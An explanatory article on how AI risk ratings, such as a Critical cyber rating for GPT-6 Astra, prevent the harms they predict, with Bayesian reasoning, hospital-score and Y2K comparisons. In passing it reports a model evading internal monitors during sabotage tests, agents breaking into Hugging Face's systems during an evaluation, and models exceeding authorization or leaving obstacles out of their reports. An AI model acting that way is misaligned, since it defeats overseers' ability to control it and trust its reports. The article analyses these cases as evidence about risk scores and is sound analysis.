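# Self-negating risk scores and the prevention paradox in AI safety

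## How a risk score can remove its own test

A risk score is a number or level used to rate how dangerous a person, system or AI model seems. Doctors, courts and AI developers use such scores to decide where to act. A score is self-negating when it prompts action that prevents the outcome it predicts. The harm is then missing from the record, just as it would be if the score had been wrong. This is now a practical problem in AI safety because large developers rate their models for dangerous capabilities before release, then add safeguards or delay release based on the ratings.

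On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", the higher of two cybersecurity levels in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to grade dangerous capabilities. The announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), said that OpenAI would soon make the model available but would at first limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Suppose a year passes and nobody uses Astra to break into a bank or a power grid. OpenAI may have been right about the model, and the safeguards kept attackers out. It may also have been right while no competent attacker tried, or it may have overrated the model. A successful attack would be limited evidence too. If criminals got past the safeguards and used Astra against one company, the rating would be more credible, but it concerned many well-protected systems, and the break-in would mainly show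 that a safeguard had failed. A lack of attacks soon after release is even weaker evidence than a year without them. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, lists no actual harm from the model's deployment, but it dates from 3 September, the day the release began.

### From evaluation to outcome

OpenAI first evaluated Astra by running it on public and private benchmarks and having experts try it against a hardened browser and operating system. The company used the results to assign a score, in this case a level. The framework sets a trigger threshold, which is the score at which a safeguard or a halt applies. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a developer whose model reaches Critical must have safeguards during development, whatever its release plans,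 and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

A safeguard is any measure that the developer applies because of the score. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful cyber requests and made refusals stricter for accounts it considered high-risk. It added classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for misuse, and monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised action. It opened advanced security work to the testers first and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue, one of the two access tiers for approved defenders that OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced. These measures can also disrupt ordinary customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that they may wrongly block legitimate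 work as misuse, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

The outcome after a safeguard is applied depends on two quantities. The untreated risk, *p*, is the probability of harm without the safeguard. Safeguard effectiveness, *e*, is the share of that risk the safeguard removes. Someone who observes only outcomes sees the remaining risk, *p*(1 − *e*), which is small if *p* is small or if *e* is close to one. A test of the score has to isolate *p*, because score validity is the degree to which higher scores go with higher untreated risk.

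Neither quantity is easy to estimate. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests built to trick it into cyber misuse, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is not *e*, because it measures one layer of protection on prompts that OpenAI chose, while real attackers choose their own prompts and try again. Monitoring results are also hard to interpret. OpenAI hopes that future models will behave well enough never to trigger its monitoring, but if a monitor never fires, the model may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing bad behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked the model to carry out certain acts of sabotage. A few days later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety documentation, that the absence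 of observed failures in its tests of the model's conduct "does not establish reliability across settings".

The chain also leaves out an earlier incident that would probably have led to some of Astra's safeguards without any Critical rating. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with stricter controls and a two-week pause in some of its training, and only soon afterwards concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for the added safeguards. So even if the safeguards explain the lack of recorded harm, the score was only partly responsible.

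### Capability, uplift and harm

A developer that publishes a rating may be claiming that the model can do something, that it would help an attacker, or that harm would probably follow without safeguards. Readers easily confuse these claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The Critical threshold in cybersecurity is a claim about capability. A model meets it if, with no human involved, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The definition does not depend on how many attackers exist or what damage they would do. Testers can check whether a model meets it before release, and OpenAI bases the rating on such tests. Later use can also support the rating without causing harm. OpenAI's researchers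 used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). This is good evidence about the specialised version and somewhat weaker evidence about Astra itself.

Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools. A very capable model gives little uplift if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so testing uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Thresholds for biological weapons are usually based on uplift, because the worry is that a novice could do what only a specialist could do before. OpenAI's lower cybersecurity level, High, combines capability and uplift. *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines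 a High model as one that can either develop working remote exploits against well-defended systems, which is a capability, or meaningfully assist with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants, which is closer to uplift.

The claim about harm goes furthest beyond what evaluations of the model measure, because it depends on facts such as how many people want to attack, whether they would get access, and how fast defenders repair their systems. It is also the only claim directly about *p*. The cybersecurity thresholds do not include this claim. When OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", it was judging the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, which does not establish how large the risk would be without them.

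Strictly speaking, then, safeguards cannot negate a capability rating, because Astra can find the flaws whether or not it is allowed to. They negate the forecast of harm that people attach to the rating. That forecast is more than a misreading, because a developer would hardly delay a release over a capability it thought nobody would misuse. The rating leads to action because someone believes the forecast, and the action then makes the forecast hard to check.

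### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI first acted on Astra before claiming that the model had Critical capability. On 7 August 2026, 25 days before the Critical rating, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capability. It therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also began to monitor every use in which the model acts through software tools, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

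A precautionary trigger of this kind describes what the evaluators know on a given day. It makes no claim that the model has the capability, provides uplift or will probably cause harm. If Astra had later turned out to fall well short of Critical, OpenAI's statement of 7 August would still have been true when it was made. A later period without incidents, however long, can therefore neither contradict nor support the statement. A critic would have to challenge the testing, by arguing that the evaluators had not looked hard enough or that a better test would have excluded the capability. In Astra's case, further testing resolved the doubt before the public release.

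The practice is older than Astra. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections from its scaling policy. The relevant threshold was written as an uplift claim, covering models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said in its announcement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed this threshold but that, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. It therefore strengthened its defences against theft of the model and added filters against a narrow class of weapons-related requests.

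OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later said it had begun preparing the month before because its models were approaching that threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had claimed that anybody would make a weapon with the help of its system, so if nobody has, that does not count against either company.

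There is a fair case for acting this way, because uplift studies take time and a developer that waits for proof of a dangerous capability may get it only after release. But a precautionary rating carries less information than a confirmed one, and a reader who sees only the level cannot tell which it is. Developers can also apply the precaution more widely. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI described planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. If a developer carried that through to release, it would use the same safeguards for every new model, regardless of the model's score.

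### Releasing with safeguards or not releasing

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release Astra with its safeguards in place. Later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", nor at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI therefore held the model back because of what it tended to do, not because of the Critical rating, which concerns what a model can do. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said more generally that the company had needed more time to meet its safety standards.

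The two decisions leave very different evidence for testing the score. After a safeguarded release, outsiders try to get past the refusals, monitors stop tasks, and approved defenders report the flaws they find. An investigator can count these events and learn from them, although none of them is the predicted harm. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so there are no public attempts at misuse to count. The cancellation did not eliminate the model's risk, because OpenAI names two routes to serious cyber harm, misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and the second also exists during internal development.

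On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Because it is a different version, its behaviour doesn't show how the cancelled GPT-6.1 would have behaved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting to users. An outsider would struggle to work out from this how far GPT-6.1 fell short.

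OpenAI has kept the Critical rating for Astra and extended it to other models. By late October it had given the rating to GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model that it recommends for work such as entering invoices into accounting software. It released Terra to all users on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, with the protections it had built for Astra. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model of the same name, also rated Critical, which only selected, approved customers can use. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November with the same rating. Within eleven weeks, OpenAI had applied the rating to models with very wide access and to one with very narrow access, so nobody can infer the safeguard from the score alone.

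If defenders get a model like GPT-6 Cyber first, they can harden the targets before others have the same tools, which lowers the untreated risk. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has already released fixes for many of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found. Even if a later release causes no incident, it happens under different conditions from those in which OpenAI first restricted Astra. Wider access in the autumn therefore does not show that the caution in September was excessive.

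### Prevention paradox, preparedness paradox, self-defeating prophecy

People often call the resulting confusion the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose originally used that name in 1981 for the fact that most cases of a disease can arise among people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% risk and 100,000 people have a 1% risk. The high-risk group produces 100 cases and the low-risk group 1,000. Rose's own example was Down syndrome. The risk rises with the mother's age, but younger mothers have most of the affected children because they have most of the children. His point could matter for AI if many weaker models together did more harm than the few above a threshold, but it doesn't help determine whether a lack of incidents refutes a risk score.

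During the COVID-19 pandemic, people began using Rose's term to describe how the public came to doubt the restrictions because the predicted spread had not occurred. The better name for this is the preparedness paradox, in which people mistakenly conclude that a danger was small because effective preparation prevented the harm. After a levee has kept a plain dry for decades, for example, people may decide that the plain does not flood and build on it. The meaning of this name has also changed. When General Omar Bradley spoke of a preparedness paradox to a congressional subcommittee in 1949, he meant that military readiness was ruinously expensive and still necessary.

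A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that prevents what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. The usual modern example is the Year 2000 computer problem. The preparedness paradox, by contrast, is an error observers make afterwards, when they see that no harm occurred and conclude that the preparation was unnecessary. They can also make the reverse error and credit the preparation when there was never much danger. A self-negating score is a self-defeating prophecy in which a written rule links the prediction to the response. A framework such as OpenAI's fixes in advance which score calls for action, so an investigator has at least a stated threshold and a dated decision to work from.

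## What a quiet record can and cannot show

An AI model that its developer has flagged as dangerous has two potential outcomes over the following year, one with a safeguard and one without it. The effect of the safeguard is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the developer can't both apply the safeguard and leave it off. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

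*Y*₀ is the outcome without the safeguard and *Y*₁ is the outcome with it, each equal to 1 if serious harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Over many flagged models, the average of *Y*₀ is the untreated risk *p*, and the average of *Y*₁ is *p*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes. A developer that follows its framework applies the safeguard to every flagged model, so the record contains only values of *Y*₁. If harm occurs in 1% of model-years (a model-year is one model in use for one year), the record fits three cases equally well: an untreated risk of 10% with a safeguard that removes 90% of it, an untreated risk of 1% with a useless safeguard, and certain harm with a safeguard that removes 99% of the risk.

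Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that conditions stay the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on believes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. For an AI model, this would mean comparing the record before and after the developer added safeguards, and assuming attackers and other defences had not changed in between. The other is to compare average outcomes between cases that got the treatment, here the safeguard, and cases that did not. That requires overlap, meaning that some cases at each score level go without the safeguard, but a rule that covers every flagged model leaves no such cases among the flagged models. Holland points out that both methods rest on assumptions nobody can test.

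### A worked example

Even without a comparison group, an observer can estimate how much a quiet year should change their belief that a risk score is valid. In a simple example, the score is either valid or not, and the observer initially gives it a 50% chance of being valid. Without safeguards, the flagged model would have a 10% chance of causing serious harm each year if the score is valid, and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. The safeguard removes 90% of the risk in both cases.

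With the safeguard in place, the yearly risk is 1% if the score is valid and 0.01% if it isn't, so the chance of a quiet year is 99% or 99.99%. By Bayes' rule, a quiet year multiplies the odds that the score is valid by 99/99.99, or about 0.99. The observer's belief that the score is valid falls from 0.5 to about 0.498.

| | With the safeguard | Without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk if the score is valid | 1% | 10% |
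| Yearly risk if it is not | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Belief in the score after one quiet year | 0.498 | 0.474 |
| Quiet years for a tenfold shift against the score | about 232 | about 23 |
| Effect of one harmful event on the odds | 100 times higher | 100 times higher |

With the safeguard in place, it takes about ten times as many quiet years to build the same evidence against the score. But even without it, an observer would need 23 quiet years for a tenfold shift, far longer than developers keep an AI model in service. Rarity also slows the test. If both untreated risks were ten times lower, at 1% and 0.01%, the observer would need 232 quiet years for a model with no safeguard, as many as for the protected model in the table. With the safeguard, the observer would need about 2,325. Removing safeguards would therefore do little to make a very rare harm testable, and it would be dangerous.

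A harmful event changes the observer's belief much more than a quiet year does, because the event is a hundred times more probable if the score is valid than if it is not. One such event raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.99, and it would take about 463 quiet years with the safeguard to bring it back to 0.5. The factor of a hundred is the same in both columns because the safeguard reduces both risks in the same proportion.

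The hundredfold shift depends heavily on the calculation's assumptions. If the safeguard removed 99% of the risk from a dangerous model and 90% from a harmless one, the event would shift the odds only tenfold. Mistaken blame could reduce the shift even more. If there were also a 1% chance each year of an unrelated disaster that investigators would attribute to the model, an apparent harmful event would only about double the odds. The calculation also assumes that the event is the harm the score predicted, and a break-in at one company would not be that harm.

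The starting belief matters too. After a quiet year with the safeguard, an observer who began at 0.9 would be at 0.899 and one who began at 0.1 would be at 0.099, so they would still disagree almost exactly as much as before. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns more generally that when there may be no failures in the data, the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to the analyst's assumptions.

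Engineers who certify critical software have faced this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a program that has run without failure for a time *t*₀, and an observer with no prior view of its reliability. For that observer, the probability that the program runs without failure for a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so there is an even chance that it will run for as long again. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. A short test can justify high confidence only if the observer was already highly confident before it began. By the same formula, a year without harm from a new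 AI model justifies even odds of a second, provided its safeguards stay in place.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that the basic message still held. But they objected to readers who had concluded from their work that there is a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can establish. The limit depends on how much failure-free operation engineers can observe and what else they know about the system.

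Later methods still treat a quiet record and a failure unequally. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates the least favourable conclusion that fits an assessor's stated beliefs. Confidence in future runs can approach certainty as failure-free runs accumulate, but only if the assessor allowed from the start that the software might have no faults. A single failure rules out that possibility and permanently lowers the maximum confidence that later failure-free runs can support. Under some starting assumptions, the method treats any failure as extremely strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable. This result partly reflects the method's deliberate caution, so it doesn't show how unreliable software usually is after one failure.

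Engineers can still use a quiet record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages, keeping exposure low at first and expanding as safe driving accumulates. An AI developer that widens access step by step can gain confidence in the protected model in the same way, but not in the unprotected model that the score was about.

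### An upper limit on the risk

An observer who doesn't want to choose a starting belief can calculate how high the risk could be, given that nothing has happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), a response to surgeons who reported no deaths or even no complications from keyhole surgery, gives a simple rule for this. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. With no complications in 100 operations, the true rate could still be 3%.

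The rule estimates how large a yearly risk *q* could be before *n* quiet years would be surprising, meaning less than 5% likely. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *q* is roughly 3/*n*.

For flagged AI models, *q* is the remaining risk, *p*(1 − *e*), so the limit on the untreated risk, *p*, is 3/(*n*(1 − *e*)). Suppose developers have accumulated 20 model-years without serious harm, and the safeguards remove 90% of the risk. The limit on the remaining risk is 3/20, or 15%, and the limit on *p* is ten times that, or 1.5. Since no probability can exceed 1, the record rules out no value of *p*. (The rule is meant for *n* above 30, but an exact calculation for 20 gives 1.39, which is also above 1.) Better safeguards make the record less informative about the score. The limit drops below 1 only after 30 model-years if they remove 90% of the risk, and only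 after 300 if they remove 99%.

Even these figures are generous, because they treat each model-year as an independent trial. Models from one developer often share the same classifiers and face the same attackers. If nobody has found a way past a classifier that protects ten models, that is closer to one success than to ten. The calculation also needs a value for *e*, which we can't get from the record.

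An upper limit is easy to misuse as an estimate. Someone who planned around a 15% yearly risk for each protected model would expect three disasters in 20 model-years, even though the limit came from 20 model-years with none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits, which analysts choose to be conservative, can backfire when used to make decisions. It recommends that analysts state what they already know about the risk and report the full range of probabilities that follows. For a flagged model, that knowledge would include results from capability tests, which the rule of three ignores.

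### Accuracy when a score triggers treatment

A hospital scores thousands of patients and sees many bad outcomes, so rarity is less of a problem. People usually check a score by counting how often its warnings come true, but acting on the warnings distorts that count. Suppose a score flags 100 patients out of 200, and that without treatment 30 of the flagged patients and 5 of the others would deteriorate. The score flags 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. If doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent 90% of the deterioration in that group, three flagged patients deteriorate, along with five of the others. The score now seems to have caught only 3 of 8 cases, and the flagged patients do better than the rest, so someone who saw only these outcomes might conclude that the score was worse than useless.

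An obvious remedy is to run the score on old records, from before anyone acted on it. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, worked out what the standard accuracy measures estimate in that case. Old records show what happened to every patient without treatment, including those the score would have flagged, but not what would have happened with treatment. The number of true positives (flagged patients who deteriorated) is therefore an upper limit on how many cases the score could help prevent. Doctors would reach that limit only if the treatment never failed.

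The count of true positives can still help a hospital choose between two scores if the treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. Schuler and colleagues give the example of one model with 100 true positives and another with 80. If the treatment works half the time, the models would prevent 50 and 40 cases, and the first would prevent more at any success rate above zero. But the treatment may not work equally well for everyone. Two models can have the same number of true positives while one finds patients whom treatment would save and the other finds patients it can no longer help. Accuracy measures would rate the models equally, although the second would prevent little harm even if it correctly identified patients at high risk without treatment.

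Many hospital systems score patients repeatedly, which also makes old records harder to interpret. Once an alert leads to treatment, the patient's later condition changes, so the part of an old record after that point describes someone who never received the treatment. Schuler and colleagues applied three counting methods to records scored by the Advanced Alert Monitor, which estimates every hour whether a patient will die or need intensive care in the next 12 hours. For the same patients and the same score, with an alert threshold of 2%, counting every hour separately gave 54,127 true positives, counting only each patient's first alert gave 11,728, and checking patients once, four hours after admission, gave 1,657. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting first alerts, because that at least estimates an upper limit on what the system could prevent.

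They also simulated patients as points moving along a line and compared the first-alert counts with a simulated randomised trial. The count usually exceeded the number of outcomes that the alerts prevented, as an upper limit should. It fell below that number at the strictest threshold because the limit is itself an estimate. The size of these gaps is hard to trust, since the paper describes 500 test patients but reports more than 900 first alerts. The main argument doesn't depend on the simulation. Without data on treated cases, an evaluation gives a best-case limit, relies on strong assumptions, or estimates nothing useful.

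An AI developer is in a worse position than the hospital because, when a model is the first to reach a given level of capability, there are no records of similar models in use without safeguards. The developer also shares the hospital's problem of repeated scoring, since repairs like those to Firefox change the conditions for the next model.

### Three readings of silence

People tend to conclude from a quiet record that the danger was exaggerated, that the safeguards worked, or that the record means nothing. Each conclusion is right under certain assumptions about *p* and *e*.

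*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the risk has been exaggerated. It compares the classic argument for expecting an AI catastrophe with the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds no sign of what that argument requires, such as sustained self-improvement by AI systems or lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues from base rates that any estimate of the risk from technology ought to start from zero, because humans have never gone extinct. Both arguments concern extinction, which is a far larger claim than a cybersecurity rating. The surgeons' objection also applies to the base-rate argument, because a count of zero is compatible with a considerable risk. Anyone alive to count human extinctions would find zero, however large the risk had been.

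A quiet record is better evidence that a danger was exaggerated when the alleged danger is large and the safeguards are weak. Suppose someone claims that each flagged model would have a 50% yearly chance of causing serious harm without safeguards, and that its safeguards stop only half of that harm. With a remaining risk of 25% a year, the chance of 20 quiet model-years would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so a quiet record would be strong evidence against the claim. This argument assumes that people with the skill to misuse the models tried to do so, and that the harm would have come to light. It also requires some reason to think the safeguards were weak. If they stopped 99% of the harm, the chance of the same record would be about 90%.

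A quiet record may mean that the safeguards worked, since a dangerous model is not enough to cause harm by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a civilisation-scale catastrophe requires both a mechanism that can produce it and an inadequate response from the safeguards. A developer may never deploy a dangerous capability, or may restrict what a badly aligned system is allowed to do. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* adds that the public easily overlooks such work. Its example is the Year 2000 problem, which some people dismissed as a hoax because nobody had shown them the programmers' effort.

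This view needs both a high *p* and a high *e*, and a record without incidents is not enough to establish either. Its defenders have to show that the safeguard did something, for instance by documenting attacks it stopped. *The drill* warns readers not to mistake "the absence of a disaster for the presence of a defence" in the case of Mythos, an Anthropic model with a limited release. Some people said the situation had been handled well, and the essay replies that no public institution had handled it, because there was not yet anything to handle.

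A longer run of harmless releases helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini considered an organisation whose method has succeeded on all *n* of its projects. The probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), given no prior view of the method and the favourable assumption that every project has the same chance of success. After five harmless releases, that is 6/7, or about 86%. A developer whose models had never been dangerous would have the same record.

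*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a quiet record is uninformative. It imagines two civilisations, one that tracks and deflects asteroids and one that ignores them. If no asteroid hits the careless civilisation, its people think their policy has worked, and if one does, nobody survives to learn that it failed. Survivors therefore always see a quiet record, however great the danger was. This argument applies only to harms that eliminate the observers, and many people would survive an attack on a power grid to record it. The careful civilisation also has a quiet record, but it can estimate the risk from the asteroids it deflects.

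Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that good forecasters earn their reputation on questions with short horizons and many similar cases, where they can correct themselves. An excellent record on elections therefore shows nothing about a forecaster's estimate for AI catastrophe. This is a reason to distrust silence about unprecedented events, but not to ignore it entirely. In the worked example, a quiet year did count against the score, by about 0.002. Silence is uninformative only when it is almost equally likely under both hypotheses, which is true for rare harms behind good safeguards but not for frequent harms behind weak ones.

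A precaution can also be justified even if the predicted harm never comes. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that if a disaster is a hundred times worse than the precaution, up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting to stop it. At that ratio, a yearly precaution is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the disaster. For the undecided observer in the worked example, the safeguard has about a 4.5% chance of doing so each year, and it would stop being worthwhile only after around 219 quiet years. A developer may therefore have been right to act on a score that later turns out to be wrong, so showing that the decision was reasonable does not show that the score was valid.

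### The charge that risk scores are unfalsifiable

People who issue a risk score can say they were right if harm occurs and that the safeguards worked if it doesn't, so a critic may reasonably ask what would count against them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They direct it at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems more powerful than humans will kill everyone if developers build them with anything like current methods. Barnett and colleagues are not neutral, since by their own account critics accuse their work of endangering the world. But they concede that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, and ask instead for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems.

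Barnett and colleagues also treat the quiet record as evidence. They write that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The book answers that friendly behaviour reveals little, because developers train these systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since the cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, and that nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence. The comparison works against a theory that can explain any behaviour. It is less persuasive about a model that has shown in tests that it can break into hardened systems, because those tests are the specific evidence that is missing in the coworker's case.

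Ratings such as OpenAI's are easier to test than the book's thesis because they concern models that already exist. A score is falsifiable as long as the developer says what it expects to see when the safeguard is absent, weakened or breached. If a cybersecurity score is valid, the model will complete realistic attacks in a closed test without the safeguard. Misuse should increase if the developer relaxes the safeguard, and attackers who get past it should achieve things they could not achieve with other tools. Each prediction has to differ from what a sceptic would predict, or the result will not show which of them is right.

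Evidence of this kind can accumulate much faster than evidence from waiting. Suppose a developer predicts that its model, with the safeguards off, will succeed in 60% of a set of simulated attacks, while a sceptic predicts 5%. If the model then fails ten times in a row, the odds shift against the developer's prediction by a factor of more than 5,000. In the worked example, an observer needed 232 quiet years to shift the odds by a factor of ten. However, the simulation tests only the model's capability, not the forecast of harm.

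At least one developer has written part of this requirement into its rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which a catastrophic outcome counts as plausible only if the developer can identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one "simulatable" threat scenario along that pathway. A critic can then check definite steps. The quoted passage doesn't commit the developer to lowering a rating if the simulated attack fails, so the developer could attribute any failure to a poor test.

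Timing also matters, because people can reinterpret even a disaster after the fact. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines that a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they should hurry to build a better system to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed. Those who had warned of misuse would call the same event proof that they were right. A developer can limit its own room for reinterpretation by publishing, with each score, the results that would lead it to withdraw that score.

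## Two historical comparisons: Y2K and patients released by court order

Some older warnings are easier to check than a risk rating for a new AI model, because investigators can look at what happened where the safeguard was missing or removed. Before 2000, some countries and many small firms did little about the Y2K bug, while others spent billions of dollars on repairs. In 1966, a US Supreme Court ruling led New York to move hundreds of patients out of secure hospitals where psychiatrists had wanted to keep them.

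### The date fault and the quiet night

Early programmers recorded years as two digits to save scarce storage, so 1965 became 65, and programmers kept doing this after storage was no longer scarce. Software that compared these dates went wrong in 2000 because it treated 00 as 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) gives the example of the German Opera in Berlin, whose payroll program calculated that a child born in 1995 was 95 years old, so the parents lost a family subsidy.

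Organisations fix errors like this all the time. Y2K, short for "year 2000", was more worrying because many systems might fail on the same night, and a failed power grid could bring down telephones, water supplies and banks. The fault could also be in embedded systems, the chips that control equipment such as lifts and pumps. Engineers often had to replace these chips because they could not reprogram them.

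Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites an estimate of up to 500 billion US dollars worldwide. Thomas gives a range of 300 to 500 billion and warns that the evidence for it is weak. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about 100 billion, including 8.5 billion by the federal government.

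Midnight then passed with very little trouble. In the first hour, the worst computer failure reported from New Zealand or Australia was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) describes a conference in January 2000 at which Y2K managers from governments and large companies classed 80% of the failures as insignificant, 16% as brief interruptions of service and 4% as significant interruptions.

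By 3 January 2000, American officials were claiming the quiet rollover as their own success and calling it well worth the billions spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000). Two weeks later, in an interview on the Co-Intelligence Institute's website, John Koskinen, who coordinated the federal effort, said the smooth rollover showed that the work had succeeded, not that the problem had been minor. He may have been right, but the rollover would have been just as smooth if the fault had been harmless.

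### The case that most of the money was wasted

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, wrote sceptical newspaper columns about Y2K before 1 January 2000. He accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, but argues that organisations wasted most of the money. For most systems he would have preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing a system only after it breaks. He would have kept full checks for the few systems that could not be allowed to stop.

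Quiggin's main evidence is what happened to those who prepared least. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italian repairs covered only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European countries, he says, ignored the problem almost entirely because they had more pressing ones. Many small firms everywhere also did little. If the untreated risk had been high, these countries and firms should have suffered badly, but they did not.

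Quiggin also argues from timing. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new date early. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to raise the alarm, estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of that year, or about twice as many in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

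The forecast was good, but a year with no critical failures does not rule out a higher risk. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the expected number for that year could have been as high as about three, which would scale up to five or six in 2000, still far from a general collapse. A larger problem is that most companies, according to Thomas, aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998. Much of the 1999 record therefore comes from repaired systems and shows the risk that remained after repairs rather than the risk without them. Quiggin replies that some of the organisations that came through the 1999 dates safely were poorly prepared. His argument supports ending the spending in mid-1999 much better than it supports a judgement on what organisations had spent by then.

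He also made an engineering argument. Designers know that software fails, so they build in backups and equipment that goes into a safe state when it loses power. A chip whose date resets whenever someone changes its battery can hardly depend on that date for anything vital. Later tests supported him. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, the rate predicted from tests in the last quarter of 1999 was 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

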